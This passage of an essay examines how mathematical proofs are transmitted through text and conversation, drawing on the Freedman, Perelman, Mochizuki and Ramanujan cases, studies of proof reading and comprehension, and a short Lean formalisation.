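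A series of lunchtime sessions at a picnic table did work. Five to ten people went through the argument with Freedman over three days, and by Friday these conversations had taught them how the proof was set up. Edwards then went home and convinced himself over the weekend that the two remaining steps were sound. Freedman had glossed over one of them, and Edwards filled it in by adapting an old argument of R. H. Bing's. Edwards recalls that for twelve hours nobody else in the world, including Freedman, understood every detail.

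Ric Ancel's memory of the hardest step differs. He stayed with Freedman for a few days before the conference and gradually saw the outline of the proof, but found the argument for this step mystifying, both in speech and in an early handwritten version. About a week after the conference, he received a new handwritten proof from Freedman and quickly believed it. Edwards thinks the argument he had heard in San Diego was already right, and after so many years it's hard to know whose memory is better. If Ancel's is, the new written proof convinced him after days of talk had not. But he was unusually well prepared to read it, because his thesis had used Cannon's theory, which provides the natural language for this proof.

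Freedman wrote up the proof quickly, and the *Journal of Differential Geometry* asked Edwards to referee the paper. Edwards wrote at least a page of notes and corrections for each page of the paper. After about four weeks he assured the journal that the paper was correct but said he couldn't produce a proper report soon. The journal published it unchanged in 1982. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Math Book Rescues Landmark Topology Proof* (2021), readers had to fill in many steps themselves. Frank Quinn, who later criticised Thurston for leaving a proof unfinished, wrote most of a 1990 book on the subject with Freedman, but it assumed background that almost nobody had. Topologists who knew an expert could still learn the proof. Many others simply used the theorem, and Freedman says that eventually nobody under 40 knew why it was true.

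Quanta Magazine overstates the difficulty when it says the written proof is impossible to follow without an expert's help. Ancel published a version of the hardest step, and Larry Siebenmann gave a complete proof of the most novel parts in French. Edwards reread the 1982 paper for his interview and found it "a wonderful exposition", as long as he ignored some of the notation and details. According to *Freedman's Hard Decomposition Theorem*, he described the argument that had convinced him in 1981 on just two sheets of paper when he returned to it forty years later. A graduate student would need far more detail than that, though someone who knows the subject would not.

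Peter Teichner, who had learned the proof from Freedman in the early 1990s, decided to rescue it. In 2013 he arranged for Freedman to lecture by video from Santa Barbara to about 50 young mathematicians at the Max Planck Institute in Bonn. Graduate students elsewhere also watched, including Arunima Ray, who later co-edited the resulting book. Stefan Behrens led the writing of lecture notes, and in 2016 Mark Powell and others lectured from these notes and began adding details. The book, *The Disc Embedding Theorem*, appeared in 2021, with 20 authors and almost 500 pages. It corrects a handful of errors in the 1982 paper, teaches Bing's methods thoroughly, and outlines the argument before giving the details. The editors wanted a motivated undergraduate to be able to learn the proof in a semester.

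For about thirty years, people learned this proof mainly from other people. But the 1982 paper was an outline that the journal printed in a hurry, so its failure is weak evidence about what a well-written text could have done. Topologists also had little reason to improve it, because they could use the theorem without understanding the proof and, as Jaffe and Quinn complained, completing someone else's proof earns little credit. The effort to recover the proof began with lectures but took eight more years, much of that time spent writing. The real test of the book will be whether readers can learn the proof from it when they have nobody to ask.

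### Perelman's preprints

In 2002 and 2003, Perelman posted three papers online that together proved the original, three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture and Thurston's more general geometrization conjecture. He used the Ricci flow, which Richard Hamilton had introduced with this kind of problem in mind. The flow is an equation that describes how the shape of a curved space changes over time. Under it, a round three-dimensional sphere shrinks but stays round. If its radius starts at r, the square of the radius at time t is r² − 4t, so a sphere of radius 2 vanishes at t = 1.

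Under Ricci flow, a lumpy sphere can develop a thin neck that pinches off before the rest has shrunk, which breaks the flow down. Hamilton proposed stopping the flow, cutting out the neck, capping the loose ends with balls and restarting, a procedure called surgery. Perelman worked out what the space looks like where it pinches, and proved that only finitely many surgeries occur in any finite time. For the spaces in the Poincaré conjecture, every piece eventually disappears. A topologist can then work backwards through the surgeries to show that the original space was a sphere.

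Kleiner and Lott, in *Notes on Perelman's Papers*, call Perelman's proofs "concise and, at times, sketchy". They found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, all of which could be fixed using Perelman's own methods. They posted notes on the first paper in June 2003, covered both main papers in September 2004, and released a fuller version in May 2006. Two other teams published detailed accounts at about the same time. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu's account ran to 366 pages, over five times the length of the original papers according to *Perelman, Poincare, and the Ricci Flow* (2008). Morgan and Tian's was a book, *Ricci Flow and the Poincaré Conjecture*.

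These readers had help beyond the text. Perelman toured the United States in April 2003, lecturing and answering questions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Gang Tian was one of his hosts, and at Stony Brook. But the tour lasted only a few weeks, and the experts spent about three more years on the details. Kleiner and Lott number the sections of their notes to match Perelman's and intend the notes to be read alongside his papers. They thank a 2004 workshop in Princeton and 21 colleagues by name, but not Perelman. Morgan and Tian drew on Kleiner and Lott's notes, the same workshop, and seminars at Princeton and MIT. Yu Ding also wrote notes to accompany Perelman's second paper, and reports that some of his own misreadings had since been found.

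Acknowledgements are a poor record of who explained what, so it's impossible to say how many of the hard points Perelman cleared up in person. Still, most of the later discussion seems to have been among readers trying to understand what he had written. They understood the proof well enough to find his mistakes, correct them with his methods and sometimes replace his arguments with their own. Someone who could only follow his steps line by line would have got stuck at the first wrong one.

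Perelman was writing for people who already knew Hamilton's work. His second paper, *Ricci flow with surgery on three-manifolds*, lists only eleven references, five of them by Hamilton. Kleiner and Lott expect even readers of their notes to have a solid background in geometric analysis, but they explain the strategy three times, with more precision each time. Morgan and Tian wanted to reach a wider audience and warned that experts may find some points "overly elaborated".

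The problem's fame also contributed to this success, since few terse papers attract three teams of experts who can spend years on them. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and it supported both the Princeton workshop and the writing of Kleiner and Lott's notes on the second paper.

### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with d, the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so d is 210, much larger than c. It is rarer for c to exceed d, as in 3 + 125 = 128, where d is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The conjecture is that for every ε > 0, c exceeds d^(1 + ε) in only finitely many cases.

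In August 2012 Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, that he said proved the ABC conjecture. The papers relied on his own theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which hardly anyone could follow. Three months later the mathematician and blogger O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that he had no proof yet, because it was his job to convince other mathematicians, not theirs to work out what he meant. Even Fesenko (2016), a supporter, admitted in *Fukugen* that the papers had been challenging to study.

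Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, illustrates the idea in elementary terms with two copies of a number system, where each number in one is linked to its Nth power in the other. For N = 2 the link preserves multiplication, since (2 × 3)² = 2² × 3², but not addition, since (2 + 3)² = 25 and 2² + 3² = 13. The height of a number is its logarithm, a measure of size, so taking an Nth power multiplies the height by N. Mochizuki says he can compare the two copies well enough to show that the height stays the same, up to a small error. If so, a height h and an error e satisfy Nh ≤ h + e, which gives h ≤ e/(N − 1), so the height can't be arbitrarily large. In the proof itself, the height belongs to a curve built from a, b and c, and the bound on it leads to the conjecture.

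In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. In their report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, they objected to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, where Mochizuki makes the comparison. They argued that if the correspondence between the copies is tracked consistently, the error has to be so large that the inequality is useless. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by oversimplifying it. Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, still devotes a long section to such misunderstandings. His own institute's journal published the four papers in 2021, but the dispute continued.

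Kirti Joshi holds a third view. In *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces III* (2024), he wrote that the proof of the corollary "appears incomplete" because it needs many different versions of a certain structure, and Mochizuki never establishes that they exist. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), he credits Scholze and Stix with noticing this, but thinks they were wrong to conclude that these versions cannot exist. He believes his own work provides them.

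Two groups are now trying to put the proof into Lean. By April 2026, Mochizuki's group had written what he calls skeletal code for the last part of the disputed step, but he did not consider it ready for release. The code treats large parts of the theory as black boxes, so even if Lean accepts it, the problem may lie in the parts left unchecked. The other group, Project LANA, began full-scale work at Japan's ZEN University in September 2024. In July 2026 it was still suspending judgement, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). Many of its members could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it, and the group could not tell whether the proof has a gap or its members don't yet understand it deeply enough.

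Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that on 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved the conjecture with the company's AI system, Claude. They had so far released only the statements of their results. Their proof, if correct, would show that Mochizuki's conclusion is true, but not that his argument works.

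Mochizuki believes he has a correct proof and that communication has failed. He describes a vicious circle in which mathematicians won't study the theory seriously until they are confident it's right, and can't gain that confidence without studying it. He says the same thing happened when he tried to explain the theory to friendly geometers who knew Lean well but IUT only superficially, and he recalls feeling "utter hopelessness and frustration". He reports that the skeletal code eventually conveyed the logic, but adds that this depends on how well its readers already understand the basic set-up.

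If the proof is wrong, there was no understanding of why it works to transmit, and the case has no bearing on whether text is enough. An error in the proof seems the more likely explanation. Scholze and Stix, Joshi and many members of Project LANA all had trouble at the same place, although the later readers knew where to look because of the 2018 report. Perelman's readers also found gaps, but they could fill them using his methods, and other experts agreed that they had. Nobody has filled the gap at Corollary 3.12 in a way that satisfies the sceptics.

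If the proof is right, both the written text and conversation with Mochizuki have failed to transmit it. Scholze and Stix spent a week with him, and Project LANA's members have been in dialogue with him. Most of those who say they understand the theory are close to Mochizuki, and several of them work with him on it. They may have learned from him what the papers don't convey, or they may all have accepted the same mistake. One way to find out would be for one of them to explain the disputed step to a sceptic, who would then explain it to another sceptic.

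### Ramanujan and Carr's *Synopsis*

Ramanujan was about sixteen and living in a small city in southern India when he got hold of G. S. Carr's *A Synopsis of Elementary Results in Pure and Applied Mathematics*. Carr coached students for mathematics examinations, and his book lists several thousand numbered results in algebra, trigonometry, calculus and geometry. The proofs are missing or very short, often just a reference to another result. A book of this kind might print 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n² and refer the reader to the general formula for adding evenly spaced numbers. The reader would have to find the border of dots, or any other reason why the total is a square, without help from the book.

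Ramanujan set out to prove the formulas in Carr's book for himself, and his early biographers say that this made each one a piece of research. Within a few years he was filling notebooks with his own results, many of them new to mathematics. If learning is measured by what a reader can do on new problems, hardly anyone has learned more from a book. He had been to school and had studied a trigonometry textbook, but as far as anyone knows he worked through Carr's book largely alone.

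Ramanujan's knowledge had gaps where Carr's *Synopsis* did. The book left out the theory of functions of complex numbers, and G. H. Hardy, who brought Ramanujan to Cambridge in 1914, doubted that Ramanujan ever properly understood it. Hardy thought this explained some false claims Ramanujan made about the distribution of prime numbers. Ramanujan also wrote his notebooks much like the *Synopsis*, with many formulas and few proofs. Bruce Berndt and his collaborators later spent about two decades proving the results in the notebooks. Nearly all the results were correct, but the mathematicians often could not tell how Ramanujan had found them.

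It isn't obvious that this counts as transmission. Carr's list gave Ramanujan true statements in a helpful order, but it can't have conveyed much of Carr's own understanding, because Carr had written so little of it down. Ramanujan worked out the reasons for himself, as most of Hadamard's respondents said they liked to do. His case shows that someone can come to understand mathematics deeply without a teacher, but not that a list of results is a good way to teach. Carr wrote for ordinary examination students, and they used the same book without reaching Ramanujan's level.

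### Prepared readers and famous cases

The people who learned from difficult papers nearly always knew the surrounding subject already. Ancel could follow Freedman's letter because he had used the same methods in his thesis, and Perelman's readers knew Hamilton's programme. Ramanujan is the exception, and he was reading about fairly elementary mathematics. But a writer can also supply background. *The Disc Embedding Theorem* includes a course in Bing's methods, and Kleiner and Lott added appendices on the techniques they used. Both works are several times as long as the papers they explain, which suggests that the original papers left out a great deal and that most of it could be written down.

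Freedman and Perelman both wrote tersely, yet three detailed expositions of Perelman's papers appeared in under four years, while an account of Freedman's work that a newcomer could use took almost forty. Perelman had more prepared readers, and they had money and a strong reason to check every step. Freedman's result quickly became a tool that people could use without studying its proof. The medium can't explain the difference, since both men published papers and gave talks.

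Talking through a proof helped in some of these cases but not in others. Freedman's lectures baffled a room of experts, and a week of discussion in Kyoto settled nothing. The picnic-table sessions in San Diego worked, perhaps because a few specialists could stop Freedman whenever they were lost. Perelman's readers held their own workshops and seminars, so they may have needed conversation too, though not necessarily with him.

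Four famous cases are also a poor sample of mathematical writing. People tell the stories of Freedman and Mochizuki because readers had trouble, and Ramanujan's because he was so successful. Almost no other papers get as much help as Perelman's did. Researchers could get a fairer sample by picking a hundred papers at random from a single year, finding the people outside each author's circle who later used the methods, and asking them how they had learned them.

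## Studies of people reading and hearing proofs

Researchers in mathematics education can avoid some of the problems with famous cases by giving ordinary proofs to ordinary readers or listeners. Most of their subjects are undergraduates, and most of the proofs fit on a page.

### At the blackboard

The sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen filmed university logic lectures and described how lecturers set aside regions of the board for particular purposes and use lines and boxes to show how a proof fits together. Michael Barany and Donald MacKenzie, who observed research mathematicians at work, argued that writing on boards and paper is part of mathematical thinking, not just a record of it. Both accounts fit Thurston's picture of people who draw, gesture and talk at the same time, but neither study measured what an audience learned.

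Lecturers often write part of their material on the board and say the rest aloud. According to AMS's *Mathematics Professors and Mathematics Majors' Expectations of Lectures in Advanced Mathematics* (2015), some reserve part of the board for the "official proof" and explain aloud how a person might have found it. This makes sense because students must learn both what an acceptable proof looks like and how to produce one, and a finished proof doesn't describe the search that led to it.

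In *Lectures in advanced mathematics*, Lew, Fukawa-Connelly and colleagues investigated whether students take in the spoken part. They filmed a professor with over thirty years' experience and a reputation as an outstanding teacher, and studied ten minutes of his course in real analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus. In those ten minutes he proved that a sequence approaches a limit if the gap between its nth term and the one before it is less than rⁿ, for some fixed r between 0 and 1.

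The professor proved this by showing that the sequence is a Cauchy sequence, which means that its terms eventually all lie within any chosen distance of each other. For example, if r is 1/2, the eleventh term is less than 1/2¹¹ from the tenth, the twelfth is less than 1/2¹² from the eleventh, and so on. Every later term is therefore within 1/2¹¹ + 1/2¹² + … = 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001, of the tenth. The calculation doesn't require knowing the limit, which is the main reason for using the method.

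When the professor watched the film, he named five ideas he had been trying to convey. Two weeks after the lecture, the researchers interviewed six of his students in pairs. The students first looked through their notes, then watched the whole proof again, then short clips of the moments the professor had picked out. Finally, the interviewer named each idea and asked whether they had got it from the lecture. The table shows when each pair first recognised each idea.

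| Professor's idea | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The terms of a Cauchy sequence "bunch up" | Clips | When told | Clips |
| The method works when the limit is unknown | Clips | Clips | Never |
| Proofs of this kind have a standard layout | When told | Whole proof | When told |
| The triangle inequality helps keep sums small | Whole proof | Clips | Clips |
| The formula for a geometric series also keeps quantities small | Never | Never | Never |

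None of the students found any of the five ideas by looking at their notes. The professor had said three times that the method works without a known limit, and another instructor who watched the film called this the main objective. The professor had also asked the class which sequences converge when nobody knows their limits, hinting that the word began with "c", and a student answered "Cauchy". But no pair of students mentioned that the method works without a known limit after watching the proof a second time.

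Lew and colleagues think the students' notes explain much of this. The professor wrote the formal proof on the board but explained the ideas behind it mostly aloud. Four of the six students had copied the board almost word for word, one had taken no notes, and only one had recorded any of the professor's spoken remarks. Informal language was another obstacle. The professor used "small" to mean that a quantity could be brought as close to zero as necessary, but one student thought he meant that an expression was less complicated.

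One lecture and six students can't establish how often this happens. The students had also learned other things, such as new ways to simplify expressions, and the researchers asked them to recognise ideas, not to solve new problems. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that speech conveys what a written proof leaves out. The professor said aloud the kind of thing that Thurston found lacking in papers, but the students mostly didn't take it in. If the professor had written "we don't know the limit, so we show that the sequence is Cauchy" more prominently on the board, at least four of them would probably have come away with it.

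Lew and colleagues also recall Richard Feynman's famous physics lectures at Caltech in the early 1960s. Many of the registered students dreaded the course and attendance fell, while the scientists and professors who came benefited most. Experts evidently get more than beginners from a talk, as they do from a paper.

### How mathematicians read

Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos interviewed mathematicians about how they read proofs and described two strategies. Readers who "zoom in" work out why each line follows from earlier ones, and readers who "zoom out" divide the proof into large pieces and ask how the pieces fit together. In the induction for odd numbers, zooming in includes checking the algebra in step 4, and zooming out means seeing the overall plan. Some mathematicians told Weber that they begin by zooming out. In a later survey, 92% of respondents agreed that they commonly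 skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line.

Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tested these reports by recording where people looked on a screen. Twelve research mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University read six short arguments and judged whether each was a valid proof. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time, and the students two thirds of the way through, whereas someone who skims first should reach it early. One mathematician said afterwards that she normally scans a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements showed that she had not done so.

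The mathematicians did zoom in more than the students, moving their eyes from one line to another about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students. The effect size (the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores) was 0.80, which is conventionally large. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock analysed one argument in detail and found that the mathematicians looked back and forth mainly where the reader had to supply a missing reason. The students did this less, and spent 55% of their time looking at formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians.

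That argument relied on the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. All the mathematicians rejected the argument, but nearly half the students accepted it.

Weber and Mejía-Ramos objected that such short proofs reveal little about how experts read real papers. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, therefore recorded mathematicians reading entire research papers, and again found no evidence of skimming. To test whether the reader's purpose matters, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, asked people to read proofs both to understand them and to check them, and found negligible differences in their eye movements.

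These results are another reason to be cautious about mathematicians' descriptions of their own habits. They don't refute Thurston's remark that he looks for the thoughts between the lines, because an eye-tracker shows where people look but not what they are thinking. Going back and forth between two lines to find an unstated reason may be what he meant. The recordings also cover only single sittings, whereas someone who spends a month on a paper may skim it on some days and read it closely on others.

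### What a comprehension test asks

Many researchers base their *proof comprehension tests* on a 2012 model by Mejía-Ramos and colleagues, which distinguishes seven kinds of question about a proof someone has read. Several of the experiments used a proof that provides examples of these questions. It shows that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7, 11 and 19 do. Researchers call numbers with this remainder "triadic" and those with remainder 1 "monadic".

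1. The product of monadic numbers is always monadic. For example, 5 × 9 = 45 = 4 × 11 + 1.
2. Suppose there are only finitely many triadic primes, namely 3, p₂, p₃, …, pₙ.
3. Let M = 4p₂p₃…pₙ + 3. The product leaves out the prime 3.
4. M is odd, so 2 does not divide it. The primes p₂, …, pₙ do not divide it, because each leaves remainder 3. Nor does 3, because it does not divide 4p₂p₃…pₙ.
5. So all the prime factors of M are monadic, and by step 1 M is monadic too. But M is clearly triadic, which is a contradiction.

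The questions below apply the model to this proof.

| What the question tests | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | Is 15 a triadic number? |
| Justification of claims | Why does 3 not divide M? |
| Logical structure | Which later step depends on step 1? |
| Main idea | Which of these two summaries of the proof is better? |
| General method | How would you define M to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 5 when divided by 6? |
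| Application to an example | If 3, 7, 11 and 19 were the only triadic primes, how would the proof reach a contradiction? |
| Division into parts | Why does the proof include a separate argument about products of monadic numbers? |

The question about general method is most like the cube problem. A reader who understands why the original proof leaves 3 out of the product can leave out 5 in the same way and let M = 6p₂p₃…pₙ + 5. The other questions concern the proof itself, and a reader could answer them all without being able to use its idea elsewhere, so a high total score is good evidence of comprehension but weaker evidence of transmission.

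The tests are also rather noisy. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis found that scores on different kinds of question reflected a single underlying ability, which justifies adding them up. But they estimated that about 45% of the variation in scores on one test came from knowledge and skills other than comprehension of the proof.

### Changing the order and adding the motivation

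In 1983 the mathematician Uri Leron proposed writing proofs in levels. The top level summarises the strategy, and lower levels supply the details. Between levels, the author may explain choices that would otherwise seem arbitrary. In his version of the proof about triadic primes, the top level introduces a number M that has a triadic prime factor missing from the supposedly complete list.

Leron then explains how to find M. The natural first guess is 4 × 3 × p₂…pₙ + 1, which resembles the number in Euclid's proof, but it need not have a triadic factor. Adding 3 instead of 1 makes M triadic, but 3 divides it, and 3 is already on the list. Leaving 3 out of the product solves the problem. Leron thus put in writing the purposes of the steps, which Poincaré thought readers were missing. He admitted that he knew no way to prove or disprove that this format was better, though some later writers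 recommended it as if research had settled the matter.

Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, tested it online with 300 advanced mathematics students from 50 leading American departments. Each student read one of two proofs, in either the usual order or Leron's format, then answered questions without looking back. The second proof used calculus to show that x³ + 5x = 3x² + sin x has no solution except 0. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the two justification questions on the calculus proof averaged.

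| Question | Primes, usual order | Primes, Leron's format | Calculus, usual order | Calculus, Leron's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a summary | 67 | 74 | 63 | 76 |
| Using the method elsewhere | 45 | 38 | 61 | 53 |
| Justifying claims | 54 | 40 | 85 | 84 |
| Applying the proof to an example or diagram | 91 | 63 | 69 | 78 |

Readers of Leron's format were somewhat better at choosing a summary, as expected, since the format includes one. They were no better at using the method elsewhere. Of the nine comparisons Fuller and colleagues made, only two showed statistically significant differences, 13 points on the calculus summary and 28 points on the example about primes. If the formats were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would still be more than a third.

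The large difference on the example may also be partly due to the wording of the question. Readers were to suppose that 3, 7, 11 and 19 were the only triadic primes, so that M is 4 × 7 × 11 × 19 + 3 = 5,855. The correct option repeated the reasoning of the usual version, that M has only monadic factors and so must be monadic. A wrong option was that 5,855 = 5 × 1,171 and 1,171 is triadic. Neither version of the proof argues this way. But readers of Leron's version had read that they should expect a triadic factor missing from the list, and 1,171 is one, so some of them may have chosen the wrong option for a fairly good reason.

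Fuller and colleagues also interviewed 18 students, 14 of whom complained that Leron's format jumped around. One had to draw arrows to connect claims with the arguments for them. Several liked having a summary at the start, but it seemed to help mainly when they already knew the method. One student objected that the explanation of M made the argument "sound like a story, not a proof". So readers may skip an explanation of a step's purpose because they think it doesn't belong in a proof. But almost none of these students had practiced with the format, and they read each proof only once, so the experiment is a poor guide to what a whole course in this format could do.

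### Adding a spoken commentary

Lara Alcock designed e-Proofs to preserve what a lecturer says, which is otherwise lost when the lecture ends. An e-Proof shows the complete proof on a series of screens that use arrows, boxes and grey text to direct attention to particular lines. On each screen, students can play a short explanation as often as they like. In one, the lecturer remarks that a function is easier to differentiate than it looks because a complicated fraction in it is a constant.

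Students liked e-Proofs, and in a survey 38 of them gave the format an average score of 25.5 out of 32. In *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017) then randomly assigned 21 students to study an e-Proof of a calculus theorem and 28 to study the same proof on paper, for 15 minutes each. The two groups did about equally well on an immediate test. When they retook it two weeks later, the e-Proof group's average had fallen by 2.8 points out of 18 and the paper group's by 1.3.

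To find out why, Roy and colleagues tracked the eyes of 34 students as they read two proofs in each format. Readers tend to pause longer on each spot when a task takes more thought. The average pause was about 300 milliseconds when students read an ordinary proof or listened to the commentary, but 287 when they looked at an e-Proof with the sound off. The effect sizes were 0.46 compared with ordinary proofs and 0.62 compared with the sound on. Roy and colleagues suggest that students relied on the commentary and thought less for themselves between explanations.

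This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The eye-tracking experiment included no delayed test, so it can't show that students who paused less also forgot more. The first experiment covered a single proof, and a different commentary might have worked better. But Alcock was testing her own invention, so the result is harder to dismiss as a hostile critic's. Students' opinions also differed from their later scores, which is another reason not to judge an explanation by how helpful it feels.

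### Training the reader

Hodds and colleagues left the proofs unchanged and trained the readers. In training that took about 20 minutes, they told students to stop after each line of a proof and identify its main idea, then explain the line using earlier lines or things they already knew, and ask themselves why the author had used it. At step 3 of the proof about triadic primes, for instance, a trained reader should ask why the product leaves out 3. The students saw an example and practised on another proof without feedback.

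In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 76 mathematics undergraduates to this training or to reading about the history of right-angled triangles. Everyone then studied the proof about triadic primes, commented on it aloud line by line, and took a 14-question test. The trained students averaged 18.2 points out of 28 and the others 14.2. The effect size was 0.95, so the average trained student did better than roughly five out of six untrained ones. Time spent on the proof did not explain the difference. The trained students also gave an average of 11.5 real explanations, compared with 5.8 for the others, and roughly twice as many explanations that supplied a definition or fact the proof had left unstated.

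The second experiment used eye-tracking and produced usable recordings from 28 students, who read one proof before their training or control activity and another afterwards. On the second proof, the trained students averaged 7.6 out of 10 on the comprehension test and the control students averaged 5.6. The trained students also moved their eyes between lines more often, as the mathematicians had done in Inglis and Alcock's experiment.

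Hodds and colleagues ran the third experiment during ordinary lectures, with 107 first-year students. Some spent 15 minutes on a booklet about explaining proofs to themselves, and the others read one about managing their time. The first group did better on a proof they read immediately afterwards, with an effect size of 0.41, less than half that found in the laboratory. Twenty days later, with no further training, the effect size was still 0.35 on a proof the students had not seen before.

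The training materials told students that the method improves comprehension, so some of them may have tried harder because they expected it to work. All three experiments took place at one university. Hodds and colleagues reported total scores, so it isn't clear whether trained students were better at using a proof's method on new problems or only at answering questions about the proof. An earlier study they cite, by Wong, Lawson and Keeves, is more informative on this point. High-achieving ninth-grade students who learned to explain a geometry theorem to themselves scored higher on later problems, especially on those least like what they had studied.

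### More explanation or more work by the reader

Leron's format and e-Proofs both gave readers more help, but neither clearly improved their understanding. The training gave students no new information about the proof but changed how they read it, and their scores rose in all three experiments. This suggests that students gain more from working out explanations than from receiving them. Hodds and colleagues cite supporting evidence from outside proof, a review by Wittwer and Renkl. It combined many studies of learning from worked examples and found that added explanations had limited benefits.

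But none of these experiments directly compared the training with an e-Proof or a structured proof, and their students and tests differed. Nor did any of them simply fill in the missing steps. Leron rearranged a proof and added its motivation, and Alcock added a commentary. The gaps in the test proofs were also small enough for many students to fill when prompted. If a paper leaves out a step that its readers can't work out, telling them to explain it to themselves won't help. The seminar at Orsay that got stuck on Thurston's outline was already working hard, and it still needed the hint he eventually supplied.

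In a study cited by Inglis and Alcock, Magnus Österholm found that undergraduates understood an introduction to group theory better when it was written entirely in words than when it mixed words and symbols. Alexander Renkl has argued that readers' own explanations are often wrong or incomplete, and recommends giving readers further explanations to fall back on. In one experiment, Matthews and Rittle-Johnson found that asking children for self-explanations added nothing when they had already been taught the concepts well.

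AI systems could in principle offer both kinds of help. In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) divided 92 people learning calculus into three groups. One group gave no explanations, another chose explanations from a menu, and the third wrote their own and received feedback from a language model. Writing explanations with AI feedback improved the explanations learners gave on transfer problems, which are new problems that call for the same ideas. This supports the emphasis on readers' own work, but the subject was calculus, and the AI system commented on learners' explanations rather than writing or explaining a proof.

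The University of Warwick's *SE-Coach* uses AI to question readers about each statement in a proof. Its publicity combines figures from two experiments, citing the gain of almost one standard deviation that Hodds and colleagues found and adding that the effect lasts for three weeks. The larger gain was measured in the laboratory immediately after the training. In the other experiment, the effect about three weeks later was 0.35.

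### Reading compared with conversation

Few studies compare text directly with conversation, and none of the experiments above does. The closest is the original 2010 version of the first e-Proof experiment, which also included a group that heard the proof in a live lecture. Fuller and colleagues report that this group did significantly better than the e-Proof group on both the immediate and the delayed test. The e-Proof and paper groups had nearly the same average over the two tests, which suggests that the lecture group probably did at least as well as the paper group.

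That result favours live speech, unlike the interviews by Lew and colleagues. But the e-Proof experiment tested comprehension of one proof, including its logic and its application to examples, whereas Lew and colleagues asked whether students had noticed the wider lessons their professor had in mind. A lecture could help students understand a proof without conveying those lessons. It's hard to say why a live lecture would beat a recorded commentary that students could replay, though students at the lecture may have concentrated more because they had only one chance to listen.

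Annie and John Selden came closer to studying conversation when they interviewed eight undergraduates about four short arguments. At first the students did no better than chance at judging which arguments were valid, but their judgements improved when the interviewers gave them chances to reconsider. Some of the benefit of talking to someone may therefore come from having to look again and give reasons, which the booklet used by Hodds and colleagues also prompts readers to do. Unlike a booklet, an expert who knows the proof can also notice and correct a reader's misunderstanding.

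Thurston's time estimates were for specialists, who already know how to fill small gaps and often want a method for their own work more than a full grasp of one argument. Many students expect to understand a proof within 15 minutes without adding any reasons of their own. Shepherd and van de Sande, in *Reading mathematics for understanding*, studied more advanced readers, but only three faculty members and three graduate students, who read from a graduate textbook. To test Thurston's estimates directly, researchers would need a new theorem and two groups of specialists who don't yet know it.

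## Machine-checked proofs, in which every step is written

A formal proof fills in every missing step, which none of the reading experiments did. Avigad reports that many authors have noted that formal proofs don't convey the same understanding as ordinary ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if papers were hard to understand mainly because they leave out logical steps, since formal proofs should then be the easiest texts to learn from.

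### The odd numbers in Lean

The theorem about the first n odd numbers takes seven lines in Lean.

```lean
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih =>
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]
    ring
```

The first two lines state the theorem. `Finset.range n` means the numbers from 0 to n − 1, so 2i + 1 runs through the first n odd numbers. The `induction` line splits the proof into two cases. When n is 0, both sides are 0, which `simp` confirms by routine simplification. In the other case, `ih` stands for the assumption that the statement holds for n. The `rw` line separates the last odd number from the sum and replaces the rest with n², which leaves n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². The command `ring` then proves this equation by the rules of algebra. *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) explains that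 Lean accepts or rejects each line and displays "No goals" when nothing remains to prove.

Even these seven lines are abbreviated. Lean turns a command such as `ring` into a much longer derivation from basic rules. A small core program called the kernel checks this derivation, but people hardly ever read it.

A reader of the seven lines learns that the proof is by induction and that the rest is routine algebra. The equation that contains the idea, with its gap of 2n + 1, isn't in the file, although Lean displays it when a user places the cursor after the `rw` line. Changing 2i + 1 to 3i² + 3i + 1 and n² to n³ in the statement gives the theorem about cubes, and Lean accepts the same five lines of proof. A reader therefore can't learn from those lines how many small cubes are in a shell. But she can use Lean to test a guess. If she tries 3i² + 3i, forgetting the corner cube, `ring` fails and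 leaves an equation whose two sides differ by 1.

Kontorovich's friends complain that they understood nothing when they looked at Mathlib, Lean's main library, even in fields where they are experts. He replies that Mathlib isn't meant to teach. Its contributors state results as generally as possible so that other proofs can use them. The friends' complaint is therefore weak evidence about formal text written for learners.

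### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

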